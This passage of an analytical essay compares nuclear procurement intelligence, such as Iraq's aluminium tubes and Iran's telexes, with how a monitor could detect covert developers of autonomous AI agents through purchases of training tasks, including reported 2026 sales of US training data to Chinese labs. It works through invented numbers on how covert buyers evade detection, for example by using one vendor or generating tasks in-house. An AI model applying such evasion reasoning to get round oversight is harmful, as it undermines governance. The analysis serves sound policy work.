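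Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories disagreed. A rotor 81 millimetres wide should be less than about 400 millimetres long, so Iraq would have had to cut every tube. In Joe's later version of the design, it would also have had to thin the walls to one millimetre, which would probably have stripped off the coating it had paid for. Iraq had tested much better designs by 1991, and it would have needed five times as many of the aluminium machines to match their output.

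The quantities did not fit a centrifuge program either. Each tube was long enough for two rotors, so the order would have supplied 120,000 rotors, nearly five times the 25,000 in the estimate. Even 25,000 centrifuges would have needed 25,000 casings, 50,000 bearings and 50,000 end caps, and nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy them.

The tubes matched an Iraqi rocket in every dimension. In the 1980s Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes of the same alloy and size as combustion chambers for copies of the Italian Medusa rocket, and UN inspectors had seen thousands of them in the 1990s. The US Navy also uses the alloy in one of its rockets. Iraq had stored the earlier tubes outdoors without a protective coating, and many had corroded so badly that they failed pressure tests or made rockets stick in the launcher, which probably explains why the new order specified anodising. By 2001 Iraq was making roughly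 10,000 rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes would have lasted about six years.

The October 2002 estimate settled the dispute by majority vote, with one vote per agency. The CIA won, though Albright notes that agencies without any centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those that had it. The Energy and State Departments dissented. State Department analysts, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, cited Iraq's "atypical lack of attention to operational security", among other things. Ibrahim had looked for factories on the internet, and the parties negotiated by ordinary telephone, email and fax. The Energy Department still wrongly agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

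The estimate's supporters also argued that Iraq was paying premium prices. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* points out that the Energy Department had already asked a US manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes, and it was higher than Iraq's price. In January 2003 Joe showed the IAEA a table comparing the tubes with two old centrifuge designs, which they only partly matched. He left out the Iraqi rocket, although he had its measurements.

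On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. After the invasion, the search team sent to Iraq found no evidence that it had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, according to the presidential WMD Commission. The commission blamed the mistake over the tubes on a "failure to do proper technical analysis" (quoted in OnTheIssues, 2005). Someone who had received classified briefings gave Albright another cause, which was that the CIA believed the Energy Department had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and the CIA was determined not to do the same. If so, the failure to notice Iraq's calutrons contributed to the false alarm ten years later.

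### Why one inference held up

| | Iran's telexes | Iraq's tubes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated end use | University teaching and research | Car parts |
| Range of goods | Several stages of making enriched uranium | One component, with no sign of the others |
| Best innocent or non-nuclear explanation | University research, which fits some items | A known rocket, which fits every dimension |
| Evidence other than purchases | Documents, interviews and, later, uranium particles at Varamin | Rocket design papers, minutes and production records |

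The false end use Iraq gave for the tubes was weaker evidence than it seemed, because sanctions banned the tubes and Iraq had to lie about them whatever they were for. A developer under a tools-only rule would also have ordinary reasons to order through a subsidiary, such as hiding its next product from competitors.

The range of goods was more informative. One set of tasks that each take several days is like the tubes, because many kinds of developer might want it. Orders from one developer across unrelated fields are more like the telexes. Even then, the monitor should state the best innocent explanation and compare it with the order as carefully as the suspicious explanation, which Joe did not do in his table. For the tax-tool developer whose vendor reported 11-hour tasks, the innocent explanation might be that complicated company tax returns take that long.

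### The chance that somebody reports a sale

Both cases began with purchases that somebody had noticed. A monitor also needs to know how likely a purchase is to be noticed, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate. All the inputs in this and the following examples are invented.

Suppose a covert developer needs 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, which is within the usual price range. The total is $10 million, or 25 contracts of $400,000. If each contract independently has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. With 10 larger contracts, the chance falls to about 65 per cent. If the developer buys everything from one vendor, which decides once whether to report, it is 10 per cent.

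A careful buyer would therefore choose one vendor and offer it an exclusive contract. The vendor's staff could still report what the company kept quiet. If 200 people wrote the tasks and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 87 per cent.

All of these figures rest on the weak assumption that reports are independent of one another. The vendors hear the same cover story from the same buyer, and the task writers sign the same confidentiality agreement. When one vendor finds the story convincing, the others probably will too. Suppose that each vendor has only a 1 per cent chance of reporting when the cover story is good, which is four times in five, and a 46 per cent chance when it is clumsy. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 25 contracts falls from 93 per cent to 38 per cent.

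Iraq, for example, had many calutron suppliers, but their number did little to expose the programme because hardly anyone was thinking about that enrichment method. A monitor could make vendors' judgements less alike by telling them what suspicious orders look like and rewarding the first to report.

### The chance that a flagged buyer is covert

A report may also be wrong. When honest buyers far outnumber covert ones, most of those flagged can be honest even if the error rate is low. Suppose that 1 buyer in 500 is covert, and that a warning sign, such as an order for unusually long tasks, flags 90 per cent of covert buyers and 5 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 buyers, the sign would flag 18 of the 20 covert buyers and 499 of the 9,980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 517 flagged buyers, about 3.5 per cent, would be covert.

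Requiring a second independent sign of the same strength leaves about 16 covert buyers and 25 honest ones, which raises the covert share to about 39 per cent. Each sign multiplies the odds that a buyer is covert by 18, because 90 per cent of covert buyers trigger it, compared with 5 per cent of honest ones. A third sign would raise the covert share to about 92 per cent.

The second sign has to add new information. Long tasks cost more to write, so a high price per task would flag mostly the same buyers as task length. Large amounts of rented computing that the buyer's stated product does not need would be closer to independent evidence. The tubes' strong alloy was also poor evidence, because a country making these rockets would want it as much as a country making centrifuges, so it should hardly have changed the odds. Their length favoured rockets, since a rotor maker had no obvious reason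 to order 900-millimetre tubes.

The result also depends on how common covert buyers are, which nobody knows for AI developers. If 1 in 50 were covert, a flagged buyer would have a 27 per cent chance of being covert. The 90 per cent detection rate would not last, because a covert buyer who learned what triggered the flag would split its orders or shorten its tasks.

These odds are good enough to justify investigating a buyer, but not punishing one. The real market is also much smaller than 10,000 buyers. With 500 buyers, the first flag would pick out about 25 honest companies and probably the covert one, and a small office could check them all.

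### What follows a flag

The IAEA usually begins by asking the state for an explanation. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues argue in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions* that an attempt to buy an item with only nuclear uses could be enough to justify a request for clarification or a special inspection. Dual-use goods are weaker indicators. When an activity leaves only weak signs, they think analysts need a scenario showing which other activities would have to accompany it.

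According to the IAEA (2025), the agency sent Iran questions in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear work, with details of the information behind them. Inspectors visited three sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. The questions also gave Iran warning, and Albright, Burkhard and Stricker write that it hastily demolished buildings at one site, Marivan, after the agency first asked to visit. Iran had cleared Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that inspectors could take no useful samples there. The agency reached its conclusions about the sites six years after its first questions.

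Investigators can also check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. The balancing machine was at Sharif University, as the buyer had said. The US supplier of other equipment believed that it was also going to the university, but in 2004 investigators traced it to the Physics Research Centre's headquarters. The same buyer made both purchases, which is a reason to check more than one item before clearing anyone.

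A monitor investigating an AI developer should start by asking the vendor for samples. In 2001 an Australian official asked the tube dealer for a sample, and the dealer brought one or two back from China. A task vendor could send copies of its files in minutes.

If the suspicion remained, the monitor would first have to order the developer to preserve its records, because a developer can delete a training log much faster than Iran could demolish a building. The monitor would then ask in writing which models the developer had trained on the tasks, what products used those models, and who else had received the files.

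The closest thing to an end-use check would be comparing the developer's answers with the training system's logs, which may show which files each run used. The monitor could also test the model on the purchased tasks and on newly written ones of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the purchased tasks would suggest that the developer had trained on them. Similar scores would prove little, since good training is meant to produce skills that carry over to new tasks. No test of a model yet provides evidence as hard to explain away as processed uranium at an undeclared site.

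Inspectors would visit the developer, examine its servers and interview the researchers who chose the tasks. A law would have to grant these powers and set the consequences if the developer refuses. The IAEA can report an uncooperative state to the Security Council. A national monitor could act faster by notifying vendors under the catch-all rule.

### When there are no records

The Energy Department's experts asked why Iraq was not buying bearings and end caps. Their conclusion from these missing records was sound because a plant of that size would have needed huge numbers of parts, and Iraq was making so little effort to hide the tubes that other orders should also have come to light. Missing records are much weaker evidence about a buyer that can make what it needs. Janssens and colleagues call it a major challenge to discover extra production in a country that already makes the relevant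 equipment. They suggest looking one step earlier in the supply chain, at purchases of rare materials and specialised machine tools.

AI developers are in the same position as that country. They can gather tasks from public code, write them in-house, or have a model write the instructions, the starting files and the grader. Model-written tasks need no seller and involve few human authors who might disclose them. If the developer uses another company's model, that company will have usage logs, but a customer generating tasks may look like any other heavy user.

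A lack of reports is weaker evidence that a developer has no covert project if such projects can make their own tasks. Suppose, in another invented example, that a monitor initially puts the chance that a particular developer has a covert project at 10 per cent, and that honest developers never prompt a report. If every covert project had to buy tasks through 25 independent contracts, receiving no reports would lower the chance to below 1 per cent. If half of covert projects made all their own tasks, the chance would fall only to about 6 per cent, and if all of them did, it would stay at 10 per cent.

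Before a monitor can call a clean purchase record reassuring, it has to say how much a covert developer would have needed to buy. The IAEA made a similar distinction in its 2011 report on Iran, saying it could verify that Iran was not diverting its declared nuclear material but was "unable to provide credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

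## A real case: American training data sold to Chinese labs

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, including Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. Nobody has reported that the sales were illegal, and the vendors had no need to disguise them. The case can therefore show whether outsiders notice large purchases of training data when nobody is trying very hard to hide them, but not how a monitor would do against a buyer who lies.

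### What the reporters found

Anna Tong, who wrote the Forbes report, described a machine-learning conference in Seoul where sales teams from the big American vendors expected to meet their usual customers. They also found Chinese labs there with lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, according to *The $500M Side Door*, an account of Tong's findings in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. None of the vendors denied selling to Chinese labs. Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers.

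Seven months earlier, in January, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's survey of the market, wrote that it believed Surge was selling RL environments to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai. It also believed the environments had "played a huge part" (as quoted by Dagher) in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with Chinese lab work: the four from August, plus Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the evidence varied by company and does not establish that all nine sold environments. The most specific finding was about Mercor. Forbes had described communications suggesting a deal between Mercor and an Alibaba employee but did not say what Alibaba was buying. ChinaTalk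 reviewed data indicating that it was buying software-engineering environments.

| Vendor | Reported dealings with Chinese labs | Who reported them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | About 2 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026; coding environments for Alibaba | Forbes; ChinaTalk |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Forbes |
| Surge AI | Environments for Moonshot and Z.ai; its chief executive went to China to meet lab executives | SemiAnalysis; Forbes |
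| Turing | Named as a seller, with no amount | Forbes; ChinaTalk |
| Scale AI | Walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds | Roko's Basilisk |

Mercor also published a training guide on 1 September, which EconoTimes describes. Mercor used 1,928 tasks written by specialists to train Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. The guide is not evidence of a sale, because anybody can download the model and train it further. But it suggests that an important purchase can be small. At $2,000 each, the top of the ordinary price range, 1,928 tasks would cost less than $4 million.

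### Where the $500 million comes from

Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the $500 million estimate, which they said came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The buyers should know what they spend, but the entrepreneurs are sellers who benefit when their market looks big. The estimate also covers every kind of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments, so it does not show how much was spent on material for training agents.

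The amounts reported for individual vendors add up to much less than the $500 million total. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to Roko's Basilisk. If half of that came in the second quarter, 2 per cent is about $6 million for the quarter, or $25 million a year. AfterQuery's $50 million brings the sum to $75 million. The remaining $425 million, about a third of Surge's reported 2024 revenue, would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors. That is possible, since Surge has probably grown, but neither Surge nor Turing has published a figure for China.

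A Chinese estimate points to a smaller market. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts China's core budget for high-end data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. Both figures can be right if a good part of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling. Otherwise one is wrong, and a monitor without access to contracts could not tell which.

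Even the larger number, $500 million, is modest by American standards. Spread evenly, it comes to about $83 million for each of the six labs. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put each leading AI lab's spending at roughly $1 billion a year.

### What would have shown the sales earlier

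Public information would probably have been enough to suspect the trade. In September 2025, almost a year before the Forbes report, Hovde urged the Bureau of Industry and Security to monitor data-annotation companies around the world. SemiAnalysis named a seller and two buyers in January. The Information had also covered Appen, an Australian company, in Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. A small office keeping a database of vendors, like the one Krawec proposes for AI companies in general, could have collected all of this and noticed that Mercor was hiring a manager for its Chinese customers. The office would have learned who was trading with whom, but very little about the data being sold.

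Supplier reports could have revealed the trade earlier. Scale AI's decision to walk away from ByteDance in 2024 is the AI equivalent of a refused enquiry, but no rule required Scale to report it. If Scale had reported the approach, and an official had then asked its competitors whether ByteDance had approached them too, the trade might have been on record two years before Forbes found it. Tencent's list in Seoul would have been even easier to report, because circulating requirements at a conference gives several vendors the same information.

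A declaration system like the one for Iraq would have received notices from only one side of each sale. American law could require Mercor to report its sales, but Alibaba would have no reason to file matching notices in Washington, and Beijing would be unlikely to require them. The Iraqi system could require notices from both sides because the Security Council had made the rules binding on Iraq and every supplier state.

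The trial list entry for training tasks, with its eight-hour threshold, might have covered some of the sales. It is unclear whether it would have covered the best-documented one, because nobody has published how long the tasks in Mercor's coding environments take. The entry would not cover ordinary labelling. Roko's Basilisk reports that vendors develop material on custom projects for American labs, then sell standard packages to several buyers. These packages are not freely available, so they would still need a licence if their tasks were long enough.

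Payment records would have worked unusually well here. Six known labs and nine named vendors make 54 possible pairs, and a bank could search for transfers between them in an afternoon. The search would be this quick only because both lists were short and the labs apparently paid without much concealment. Payments through a subsidiary in another country would have taken longer to find. The bank also could not tell from the records whether a $4 million payment was for agent tasks or image labelling.

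The catch-all control would have helped least. The May 2025 statement depends on a vendor knowing of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and an order for a coding environment does not reveal one. Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu, is a possible exception because the Commerce Department has put it on its Entity List. An American firm generally needs a licence to send a company on that list any software, even software that is not on the control list. Delivering an environment to Z.ai as a file may therefore have required a licence, though hourly expert work probably would not have. The government keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any vendor applied.

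People in the industry talked, and reporters obtained communications and data. This resembles the nuclear record, where insiders and intercepted messages revealed more than licensing offices did. The main difference is that these insiders risked annoying a customer, not going to prison. Employees helping a developer break the law would be more careful about what they said at a conference.

### Extending the bulk-data rule

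Dagher's article in Lawfare offers the most detailed proposal to stop the sales. He starts from an order that President Biden signed in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. By April 2025, the Justice Department had turned the order into its Data Security Program, which bars data brokers, for example, from selling Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to Chinese companies.

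Section 202.249 of the programme's rules excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A simulated accounting office with 300 tasks and a grader contains no real person's records, so a vendor may sell it to anyone the programme covers. Dagher wants the president to sign a new order declaring that supplying AI development services to countries such as China is an emergency. The Justice Department would then write a rule on "covered AI development services", which would range from experts' worked reasoning to RL environments.

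The rule would bar vendors from selling directly to Chinese developers on a government list. For every other buyer, the vendor would have to establish who really owned the company and what the data would be used to train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. The Justice Department could update the list of developers and the categories of data as the market changed.

Protections for speech create two legal obstacles. A task set is written material, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict what Americans publish. The Berman Amendment also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films from IEEPA, so presidents cannot use its emergency powers to block trade in them. Dagher would address these obstacles by regulating a service. His rule would cover data that a vendor designs to a customer's specification, but not open-source environments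 or datasets available to the general public. He notes that the existing bulk-data rule rests on the same legal basis.

This answer leaves unclear how to treat the standard packages that Forbes described, which are neither custom work nor available to the general public. A vendor builds each package once and offers it to several labs, which makes it look much more like a book than a service. If the courts treated such packages as informational materials, the rule would miss the products that save Chinese labs the most time, because a buyer of ready-made data can skip some of its own trial and error. Covering them would make the rule harder to defend as a rule about services.

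Dagher also responds to the objection that data is too easy to move. Vendors have only a few, well-known customers, so checking them is far easier than checking an AI company's millions of users. Under existing law, informers who report IEEPA violations receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects, paid from a $300 million fund. The largest vendors each employ tens of thousands of contractors who could become informers. He concedes that some data would still get through, but smuggling has not led the government to abandon chip controls.

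The rewards could matter a lot. In the earlier example of 200 task writers, a 1 per cent chance that each would report an order made at least one report 87 per cent likely. If each person's chance were only 0.2 per cent without a reward, that figure would fall to 33 per cent. Under Dagher's rule, the informer also has to know that the customer is Chinese. A salesperson knows this, but a tax lawyer writing tasks at home may not. Under a tools-only rule, the person reading the tasks would often be better placed to report.

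Data consultant Sean Cai argued against a ban, telling Forbes that it would damage American open-source work because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own expert networks. His argument seems to assume that many vendors need Chinese revenue to survive. Mercor apparently doesn't, since it gets 2 per cent of its revenue from China and 91 per cent from a handful of model developers. AfterQuery would find its $50 million from China harder to replace.

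### Responses in Washington and Beijing

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded at the end of August. King (2026) quotes him in the New York Post story *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* as saying that companies should not sell to the US government while helping firms the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Two of the four vendors sell to the US government. Surge counts the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told employees in late July about a new federal contract.

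McCaul's condition would not require a new theory of what training data is. Before signing a contract, the government could ask the vendor to disclose its foreign customers, and a vendor that answered falsely would face consequences. But the condition would apply only to vendors that want government contracts, and a company could decide that its Chinese business was worth more than those contracts.

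Chinese state media treated the demand as a sign of weakness. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) stressed that one of the four companies earned only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue in China. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), accused American politicians of trying to extend restrictions from chips to data and talent. In October, Christensen's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) covered another American report, which warned that the sales endangered national security.

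On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models in American business. The report states in its third finding that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The rest of that finding is about how Chinese developers have extracted capabilities from American models by using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

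None of the report's five recommendation headings mentions data vendors. They cover building an American alternative, knowing which models businesses run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting rules with allies. The committees focused their investigation on companies that use Chinese models, requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. With similar requests to Surge, Mercor and Turing, they could probably learn more about the trade, and faster, than reporters have.

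China has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on its own export controls, according to Dagher. A Chinese rule on training data would give Beijing, but no one else, records of what Chinese companies send abroad.

The trade has continued. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in late November that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, on the Russian business site RB.RU, reported that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales in early December, and that Mercor's chief executive denied having helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Competitors could be useful informants for a monitor because they hear about lost deals, but their reports would need checking because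 they gain when a rival loses customers.

### Denying data and detecting agents

Dagher and McCaul want to keep something valuable from a rival country, so for them the buyer's nationality settles most cases and a completed sale is a failure. A monitor of a tools-only rule would want to know whether any developer, American or Chinese, was training an autonomous general agent. The buyer's nationality would be almost irrelevant to that monitor, and a completed sale could be useful if the monitor learned what the data contained.

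Reporters mostly discovered who bought the data and how much they spent. One of the few facts about content is that Tencent asked for material on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. These requests have some of the breadth a monitor would look for, and the interest in self-improving AI would justify questions to any developer. But Tencent runs payment services, sells cloud computing and builds AI models, so it has ordinary reasons to want all three. The Alibaba sale is also ambiguous, because coding environments can train a programmer's assistant as well as an autonomous agent. ChinaTalk raised the possibility of dangerous environments in cybersecurity or biology but said it had not established any such sales.

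The most useful part of Dagher's proposal for detection is the duty to ask what the data will be used to train. Vendors would have to ask buyers in general to find the ones with hidden Chinese owners, so if the law made them keep the answers, their records would include American developers too. An outright ban on sales to listed companies would not help with detection, and it could make monitoring harder by sending buyers to suppliers that an American monitor cannot question.

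Those suppliers are growing quickly. Dagher cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. By September, investors were reportedly discussing a $300 million investment in UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, at a $2.5 billion valuation. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) says Alibaba was the rumoured lead investor, and that recordings of people working on a computer sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or about 10,000 yuan when they show a complete process. These prices, roughly $150 to $1,500, are close to what American vendors charge for a task.

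Quality is a serious weakness. Huxiu's November article describes one case in which subcontractors passed a 5 million yuan order down the line until the rate was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. They labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded the rest. Chinese labs now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. A ban on American sales would therefore do Chinese labs some harm today, but they are already learning to manage without the American vendors. The layers of subcontracting would make it hard for a monitor to find out who wrote a task or for whom.

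Some labs bypass vendors. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert recruit teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals directly and pay them 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). This leaves no contract between companies for a monitor to find, but the recruiting is public and the professionals can see what a model has to do in each task. ByteDance is also buying more from outside. In August it raised its data operation to the same level as its main business units and put it in charge of purchasing for the whole group, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026).

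An American monitor would find it easier to track sales from Mercor's planned office in Asia than UniPat's growing sales. Mercor would still be an American company wherever it signed a contract, so a reporting law could require it to hand over the order and a copy of the tasks. The law could not compel a Chinese vendor selling to a Chinese lab to do the same, so a monitor would again have to rely on job advertisements and people willing to disclose the sale.
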